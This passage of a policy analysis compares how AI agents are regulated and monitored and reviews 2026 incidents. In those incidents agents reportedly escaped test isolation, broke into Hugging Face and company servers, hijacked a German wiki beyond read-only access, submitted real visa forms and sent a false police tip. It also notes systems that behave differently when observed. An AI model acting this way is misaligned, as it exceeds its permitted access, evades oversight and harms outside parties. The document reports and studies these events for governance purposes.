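The *Agentic AI addendum*, separate advice from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, is wider in scope. It calls for monitoring of drift and of changes in an agent's surroundings, including its authorisations. An organisation that followed it would have a record of the day the office assistant gained access to the bank account. The organisation would also shut down agents it no longer used, which might otherwise keep their access.

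### US federal measures

The June 2026 executive order that Backer includes in his comparison calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government had used export controls against Anthropic in the same month, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still withholding details of the framework in early November.

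Early access lets the government find dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them, but it cannot show what customers will later connect to the model. While the details stay secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the government tests models as parts of agents.

NIST works on voluntary standards. According to the book, NIST's existing guidance on generative AI does little more than mention agents. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards, which covers industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. Companies may follow such standards because customers write them into contracts, but a standard alone does not give any authority the right to see what an agent has done.

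### California and New York's rules for large developers

The binding US rules on advanced AI come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines mostly in terms of catastrophic harm. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, and its amended version applies from January 2027.

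This trigger doesn't depend on a model's intended purpose, so a large developer can't escape SB 53 by excluding risky uses in its terms of service, and it doesn't need to reclassify anything when customers attach new tools. The law also covers models used only internally, and large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The revenue test spares start-ups the full safety framework, which would be a heavy burden for them.

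SB 53's trigger still depends partly on training compute, so the law shares some of the weaknesses of the EU's threshold. Its larger gap is that it places no duties on companies that only build agents on other firms' models. The Irish firm has trained no model that meets the trigger, so it would have no duties even if its agent rejected a million applicants a year. The Californian developer might be covered, but an unfair rejection falls far short of what the law defines as a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

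Even in serious cases, the developer can report only what it knows. If its contract prevents it from reading customers' data, it may learn of an accident from the news. Developer-based rules therefore work well for overseeing a few powerful companies and their models, but covering deployments requires additional rules.

| Instrument | Attaches to | Binding? | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models by capability, systems mainly by purpose | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Monitoring and incident reports |
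| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Gradual release, alerts, repeated tests |
| China's Opinions | Agents, by sector and impact | Mainly a plan for later rules | Traceability in key uses, recalls in sensitive sectors |
| UK regulators' papers | Firms' conduct under existing law | The papers no, the laws yes | Human-led reviews, correction, logs |
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that build or run agents | No | Continuous security monitoring |
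| US federal framework | The most advanced models | No | No published duties |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers | Yes, in New York from 2027 | Reports of critical incidents |

### One deployment under several regimes

To find gaps between such rules, the data governance book tests whether a system is "compliant yet ungoverned" at a given layer. This means that the system satisfies every applicable instrument, but no instrument sets a duty specific to that layer, and harm can still arise there without the rules preventing or recording it. The book's example is an invented medical system in an Indian clinic without a doctor. The system reads chest X-rays and can order follow-up tests on its own. It books a test for a patient despite a note in the file that the patient has declined further tests. According to the book, the developer has complied with every Indian instrument that binds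 it, and none governs that action.

The recruitment agent could fall into a similar gap across borders. Suppose the German employer also has offices in London and Singapore, and all three offices use the agent with the same Indian database. Each office loses a few candidates with Portuguese degrees.

The Singapore office logs the agent's actions and reviews its alerts, but reports to nobody. The London office keeps records for the ICO, which would normally look at them only after a complaint or in an audit. The Californian developer has published its safety framework and has no critical incident to report. The employer's security team has followed the Five Eyes guidance and found no intruder. From December 2027, the Irish firm may also have to monitor the agent under the AI Act, but it would report serious incidents to authorities, and the firm may see each low score as an ordinary result.

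India's data protection law comes closest to addressing the actual fault. Section 8(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires data to be complete and accurate if it will be used to make a decision about a person. But most of the Act's duties start only in 2027, and Section 17 exempts Indian companies from many of them when they process data on people outside India under a contract with a foreign company. That exemption could cover the Brazilian applicant's data, depending on the database operator's contracts.

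In this example, the fault can continue even if everyone follows the rules. Each authority could obtain some of the evidence, but the pattern is visible only when someone compares the three offices, and none of the instruments assigns that task to an authority.

### Common rules and national experiments

One reason for common rules is that separate authorities can't combine records that firms keep in different forms. Even the definition of "agent" varies. IMDA focuses on agents built on language models, while the DRCF includes other algorithms, such as recommender systems. A firm may therefore record the same product as an agent in London but not in Singapore.

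Geopolitechs warns that if China and the United States developed incompatible systems for agents, the result could resemble a split internet. It argues that full global standards are unlikely, but that countries will need some basic agreement on safety protocols, logging, permissions and risk controls. This position is modest and fairly convincing, since even governments that disagree about the purpose of AI regulation want to know which agent took an action and who authorised it.

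Common international rules would stop companies from choosing the most lenient country for their monitoring. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and governments would have to commit to rules before they know which ones work. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Singapore can revise its framework within months, and its mistakes don't bind other countries. National rules can also fit existing law. US law, for instance, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit whether a person or an AI system made the decision, so an international rule on agents would add little there.

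The case for letting jurisdictions experiment is weaker in practice than in theory, because governments learn from an experiment only if it runs and somebody measures the results. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a version that drops the duties to assess impacts and prevent algorithmic discrimination. The original never took effect, so other states learned something about the politics of such a law but nothing about its effect on agents. A federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which may end other experiments early. Backer also suspects that governments copy one another through benchmarking, so some national approaches may be less independent than they look.

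Governments would do better to standardise the records kept on agents and leave most of the substantive rules to each country. They could agree on a minimum log of an agent's tool calls and permissions, and on a way for authorities to exchange findings about faults, without agreeing on whether recruitment is high-risk. They would have to settle how to protect personal data and trade secrets in those exchanges, which is difficult but a narrower task than negotiating a global AI law. If the UK's ICO found that a recruitment agent was dropping candidates with Portuguese degrees, for example, it could ask its German and Singaporean counterparts whether the same was happening there.

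## Surveys and field tests of agents in use

The legal arguments so far rest on the text of laws and on hypothetical examples. Observations of real agents can test some of these arguments, but most of the evidence concerns coding agents, and companies that sell agents own the largest datasets. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's research institute HAI, found that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 but that their use of agents "remains early".

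### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. It also needed some sign of influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public, general-purpose product that customers could use without programming. These criteria exclude specialised products such as a recruitment agent, so the Index is better evidence on products like the office assistant.

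Seven researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, such as the models it can use, the actions that need approval and the safety tests its developer has published. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents. They asked the developers for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. Noam Kolt, a senior author of the Index, also co-wrote the article by Gardhouse and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent.

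No later edition of the AI Agent Index seems to have appeared. Its *Further Details* page still presents the findings as a snapshot of 31 December 2025.

Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers, who run their own models. This is good evidence for regulating models, because duties on three American companies would affect most of the agents in the Index. The US export order of June 2026 relied on the same kind of dependence. However, the Index's selection criteria may exaggerate this dependence, since they favour well-known products from large companies over agents that small firms build on open-weight models.

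Information on safety was much harder to find. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were empty. The developers of 25 agents published no results of internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) that covered the agent as well as its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

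The count of four may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers count only two dedicated cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but several of its entries refer to the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on.

An empty entry in the Index means that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may still have tested the agent, and the AI Act mostly requires companies to give their documentation to authorities and business customers, not to the public. The Index therefore shows how little outsiders can learn about an agent's safety rather than how safe it is.

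The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, which let companies assemble their own agents and often leave the safeguards to those companies. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze. The many-hands problem arises here because the platform can't foresee every customer's use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Developers documented a pause or stop function for 20 of the 30 agents. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an employer halting one faulty hiring round might also have to interrupt its other agents.

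### The tools that agents use

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied agents' tools instead of the agents themselves. The dataset covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Stein used an automated classifier to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse data or act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.

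Tools that take actions grew from 27 to 65 percent of use over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or an entire computer. This growth makes agents harder to assess before release, because an assessor who finds "web browser" on an agent's list of tools learns little about which services the agent will contact.

About half of the use was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and 5 percent in China. The figure for China is probably too low, because the location data came from a download site that mainly serves Western developers. Some risky tools were popular in just one country. Most users of one tool that executes financial trades were in Cyprus, so a regulator there might notice a problem that others would miss.

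Stein had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools, and a download doesn't show that any agent called the tool. The dataset also leaves out the private tools that companies build for themselves. Software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads, so the figures provide little evidence about agents in recruitment or medicine.

### How closely people supervise agents

Developers can observe agents more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines data from Claude Code with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through the company's public interface. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of it.

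In Claude Code, people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction.

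Among customers' own agents, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure could be too high, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, or too low, because Anthropic can't see reviews that take place later in a customer's own software.

Anthropic also cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same run. If the Irish firm's recruitment agent used Claude, Anthropic could examine the call that scored the Brazilian candidate and the call that sent the rejection, but it might not be able to connect them and so reconstruct the hiring decision.

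Only 0.8 percent of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These included emails to customers. Nearly half of the calls came from coding, where programmers can undo most edits, so the share could be much higher for a recruitment agent.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though its data offer some support. The data are not evidence against the narrower advice in Singapore's framework to require approval before irreversible actions. If such actions make up less than 1 percent of calls, checking them would add very little work for most users.

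A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), shows how routine approval can become. Users accepted 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

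On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check as Claude Code's default on its individual and team plans. Customers who had set their own default kept it, and enterprise customers had to opt in at first. The change made part of the AI Agent Index out of date, since its entry for Claude Code describes manual approval as the default. It is also an example of a provider altering human oversight after release without changing the model or the product's purpose.

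Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. So a user may know the goal well but have only a vague idea of the steps. The study excludes agents that run without a person in the session, which are the hardest to supervise, and it again relies on a model to classify the transcripts.

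Independent surveys are smaller but include other developers' products. Among the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3 percent checked the result after the agent had finished and 30.8 percent reviewed its changes step by step. About a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time. Checking at the end works for unreleased code, but it would be too late if the agent had already sent a rejection email.

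*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), one of the few studies to look beyond coding, collected 306 survey responses and 20 interviews. Its cases include insurance claims and human resources. Stein cites its finding that agents in use mostly handle tasks with few steps, but that finding is a year old, and agents can now handle much longer tasks. Only 35 respondents reported how many people used their system, so the survey gives little idea of how many people a faulty agent could affect.

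### The same product in different settings

Whether people use an agent also depends on where they work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how much individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff used OpenAI's Codex agent. Over 28 days, fewer than 1 percent of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex, compared with 17.3 percent of users in organisations and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

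Johnston and colleagues reason that adoption would be more similar across these groups if it depended only on what the model can do. They point to differences in access to files, managers' expectations, staff skills and arrangements for reviewing the work. The comparison is only suggestive, because people chose their own plans and employers, and OpenAI's staff face no limits on use. The study, which OpenAI ran, also measures how much people use agents, not how often the agents cause harm.

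Users are also giving agents more ambitious work. Since January, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, and a person can hardly follow every step of that many at once.

Project Vend, Anthropic's vending machine experiment, is a small field test of how much the setting affects results. In the first round, Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked and didn't notice that they were exploiting it. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

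In the second round, the same system did much better at Anthropic's offices than at the *Wall Street Journal*. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, but the headline of the *Journal* article they cite gives it as "Hundreds of Dollars".

The results probably differed because the customers were different. A vending agent's results depend on what people ask for, how hard they bargain and whether anyone checks its prices, and reporters had good reason to test what they could persuade it to do.

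Two sites are too few to confirm this explanation. Nobody assigned customers at random or repeated the trial, and the same agent can make different decisions on the same task, so some of the difference may be luck. One expensive gift, such as the PlayStation 5, can decide whether a small shop makes a profit. A better test would run the same version of the agent in perhaps twenty offices for several months and compare the variation between offices with the variation between months in the same office.

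The experiment also gives some support for rules on models. People talked the agent into bad deals in both rounds, so this weakness probably comes at least partly from the model. If so, Anthropic could reduce it for all its customers at once, which no shop owner could do. Because so many agents depend on three developers, requiring those developers to find and fix such weaknesses would have a wide effect. A given shop's losses would still depend on who its customers are and whether its owner checks the accounts, which the developer does not know.

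### NIST's study of monitoring after release

If results vary between settings, someone has to monitor the agent in each one. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues examined what makes this difficult.

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The third, with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, although the report's appendix gives the total as over 250. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and the reviewing team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own obstacles. The last column of the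 table applies them to the invented examples.

| Category and question | Obstacles reported | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Drift, missing ground truth, no agreed baselines, few ways to compare models, cost of long-term tracking | Low scores for Portuguese degrees look like ordinary results |
| Operations: is the service reliable? | Fragmented logs, costs beyond computing | Firms in Ireland, California and India each hold part of the record |
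| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | Little research on feedback between people and AI, little knowledge of users, burden of collecting feedback | Recruiters stop questioning the scores |
| Security: can someone attack or misuse it? | Systems that behave differently under observation | An agent behaves well only during an audit |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Complex and changing laws, little tracking of breaches of terms of service | Cedar doesn't notice that a customer ranks applicants |
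| Large-scale impacts: does it benefit people? | No agreed measures, harm spread over many people, open-weight models | Each office loses too few candidates to report an incident |

Rao and colleagues cite research finding that ground truth, the correct answers used to check a system's output, is often late, expensive or unavailable once the system is in use. An employer, for example, seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

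Technical designs for tracing agents try to fix fragmented logs, where different parts of a system keep separate records that are hard to combine. Better logs would not provide the missing ground truth, though, so an employer could have a complete record of a decision and still not know whether it was right.

Other obstacles affect all six categories. Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, shortages of money and experts, and products that change faster than anyone can review them. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent.

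Incentives may be the hardest of these to change. Customers don't always want to pay for monitoring, and companies that share information about failures risk lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. One participant noted a "lack of incentives to report incidents". The Irish firm, for example, would have to pay to look for lost candidates and would be embarrassed if it found them, while applicants and other firms that use the same database would get most of the benefit. A legal duty to share findings would help more here than another voluntary standard.

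Most of these problems would also arise with a chatbot or a program that predicts hospital admissions. Rao and colleagues made only scattered findings specific to agents, many of them from the literature:

- Companies have no standard way to identify agents, so unexpected activity is hard to trace. Identifiers can also threaten privacy, since the timestamps and details in an incident report may reveal who the user was.
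- When several agents work together on different machines, delays in communication make it impossible to record the state of all of them at the same instant.
- Long tasks are expensive to monitor.
- An agent and its surroundings can both change, which makes it harder to find out why its behaviour has shifted.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that monitoring of deployed AI in general is immature than that agents are uniquely hard to monitor. It records what practitioners said and wrote, but does not measure how many companies lack usable logs or how often monitoring misses a fault. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before much of the growth in agents that Stein and OpenAI later measured, so participants in a new round might well discuss agents more.

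Compliance and operations were among the least discussed categories, although regulators depend heavily on both. Participants could not agree on who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale will not cover an office assistant outside the high-risk class, even if a customer has connected it to a bank account.

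## Case reports of agent incidents in 2026 and who was told

In 2026, AI agents from several large developers entered or misused other people's computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company's servers and took over a German website, and one of Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Most of these agents were in tests or training, so the cases are weak evidence about products like the recruitment agent, but better evidence of how soon developers notice that their agents have misbehaved and whom they then tell.

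### A German wiki and a software registry

In May and June, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German website about programming. OpenAI had allowed them only to read the site, but they published more than 18,000 posts on it and used it to exchange messages. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective, a research group, discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

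No monitoring had caught the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they disclosed it. OpenAI's explanation was that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting in unintended ways.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the EU. Benton and The Next Web write that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report, but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI did not report the case. The conflict may come from the spokesperson's wording. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he confirms only that the Commission had an incident report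 from OpenAI, which had also filed one about a break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish these reports, so outsiders can't check.

The second case from May concerns RubyGems, an online registry where programmers publish software for the Ruby language. Its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like an attack (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). On 11 September, independent researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI agents.

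OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. Researchers who had no duty to investigate gave the maintainers a likely explanation after four months.

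### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

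The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also used four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events inside the company:

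| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after agents overload an internal service; the leaders of the response don't realise how significant the messages are, and the tests later resume |
| 10–12 July | Agents use other people's Hugging Face credentials and enter its servers |
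| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Before that, from late May to 19 July, the company had the evidence, but it had not reached the people who could act on it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that eight-week delay.

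Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, but it could not have worked out the cause. Its logs recorded what the agents did on its servers, while OpenAI held the records of which models they were and what task they were working on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore needed OpenAI's consent to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They state in their report that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

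This is the best independent evidence in any of the cases from developers' own tests, though it comes from three people on a short visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators conducting a thorough inquiry would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier occurrences. METR also suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. That seems sensible, since a company whose servers an agent has just entered can't wait for a full study of how the developer trained the model.

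### Break-ins during other cybersecurity tests

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By the next day, Anthropic and OpenAI had briefed the European Commission, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident, and that Anthropic's and Meta's agents had internet access by mistake. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool to block attempts to leave a test environment. Meta promised to publish more after its investigation.

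Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. It waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA. Soares dates Google's statement to 18 September and reports Google's explanation that the model had treated the companies' systems as part of the exercise. The case involved a developer, a separate laboratory and three victims, so it comes closer than most to the many-hands problem.

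The UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents in a fictional cybersecurity scenario and found that some had acted against real people and organisations. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's agent was responsible for 17 of those actions. Because the institute published the total number of runs, readers can calculate that agents took such actions in about 8 percent of them. Without such a total, a list of incidents can't show whether a model misbehaves often or its developer looks harder than others.

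### Government websites in Australia and the United States

An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

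The apology is about the right problem. A developer wants to establish the facts before it reports anything, partly because an early report may be wrong. But the website's owner needs a warning before then, even an uncertain one, so that it can check its systems and preserve its logs. The warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several incidents that did not involve a break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to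 the government.

In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip apparently did no damage, but a false tip that accused a real person might have.

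These two cases are more like ordinary commercial work than the break-ins are. An agent filled in a form and pressed a button, much as the recruitment agent books interviews and sends rejections. A security team looking for intruders would probably not have noticed this, because anyone may submit a tip.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

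| Rule | Event to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for its signatories | The same, including cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
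| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

Under Article 55, a provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report, although a report can still lead an authority to ask difficult questions.

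The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes and criticises for its vague terms. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
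- serious harm to property or the environment

A cyberattack is not on this list. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding.

SB 53 sets a higher threshold. Its definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model when these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

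### Each case against the definitions

| Case | Serious incident under the AI Act? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Probably not, without proof of serious harm | No |
| RubyGems | Doubtful, because OpenAI has not confirmed an attack | No |
| Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to California officials |
| Companies entered by Claude and Gemini | Depends on whether a cybersecurity breach is enough | No |
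| AI Security Institute's tests | Doubtful without evidence of serious harm | Probably not |
| Medicare portal | Depends on whether a cybersecurity breach is enough | No |
| Visa applications | Probably not | No |
| Philadelphia tip | Probably not | No |

These answers are based on the harm that companies and authorities have made public. They also assume that the model is covered, which is uncertain for a small model such as Haiku 4.5.

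None of the cases clearly falls under California's law, mainly because nobody was killed or injured. The best argument for reporting the Hugging Face break-in would rely on deception, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and the test measured hacking rather than dishonesty. But a developer would also have to accept that the episode demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials decided the break-in fell below the law's threshold.

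New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help a hacked company if the law doesn't require the developer to report the incident.

The deadlines would still have made a difference if the definitions had been wider. OpenAI would have met even the 72-hour limit in the Hugging Face case, because it told the public a day after making the connection. It would have missed every fixed deadline in the table in the Medicare case, where it said nothing for a month. Google would also have missed them all with its delay of nearly two months, assuming it knew about the Gemini incident early on. Whether Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline for the Philadelphia tip depends on when it found out, because the deadline runs from discovery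 and does not require a company to look for incidents.

### The dispute over Hugging Face

Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. They write that the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, seriously harm property or infringe fundamental rights. For this reading they link to a legal analysis in Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). But that analysis finds that the incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be.

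The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. The agents obtained private data. If this included personal data, somebody may have breached the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right, and such a breach could satisfy the third item in Article 3(49). The definition also includes indirect consequences, and the Code's five-day deadline would make little sense if cybersecurity breaches were never serious incidents. But the Code is voluntary, and lawmakers could have listed cyberattacks if they had wanted every one reported.

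A duty to report the Hugging Face break-in seems more likely than not, at least if the Act covers the models involved. The argument for a duty would be much weaker if the agents had broken in the same way but found no personal data and done no lasting damage. A regulator could learn just as much from that incident, though, because the difference would be what the victim happened to store on its servers.

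OpenAI did report the incident, so the question remained theoretical. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's silence about RubyGems and the wiki that the company may interpret the duty narrowly. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases of misalignment. A company that sets a lower reporting threshold than the law does can raise it again when disclosure becomes damaging.

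### Models that are not yet on the market

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that there was no clear duty to report because the model involved was unreleased. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a model is "placed on the market", meaning first supplied in the EU by its provider. The duties in Article 55 likewise apply only to providers of models on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research prototype, which it never intended to release, drove most of the attack.

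But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for it under the Act. According to OpenAI's own account, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, but that hardly makes it a different model.

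The objection holds in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI happened to test a released model alongside the prototype. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, it would have had a much stronger argument that it owed no report, although the damage might have been almost the same. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether that argument applies to the agents on the German wiki.

Some lawyers read the Act more broadly than cep does. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Recital 97 offers some support, because it exempts a provider's own model only if the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial product might fail the first condition, and a model that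 copies strangers' data might fail the second. The argument is weaker for a prototype in a hacking test, particularly because a recital cannot override Article 2(8).

Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a provider sets up to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company does not fit this definition, because nobody set up the escape as a trial.

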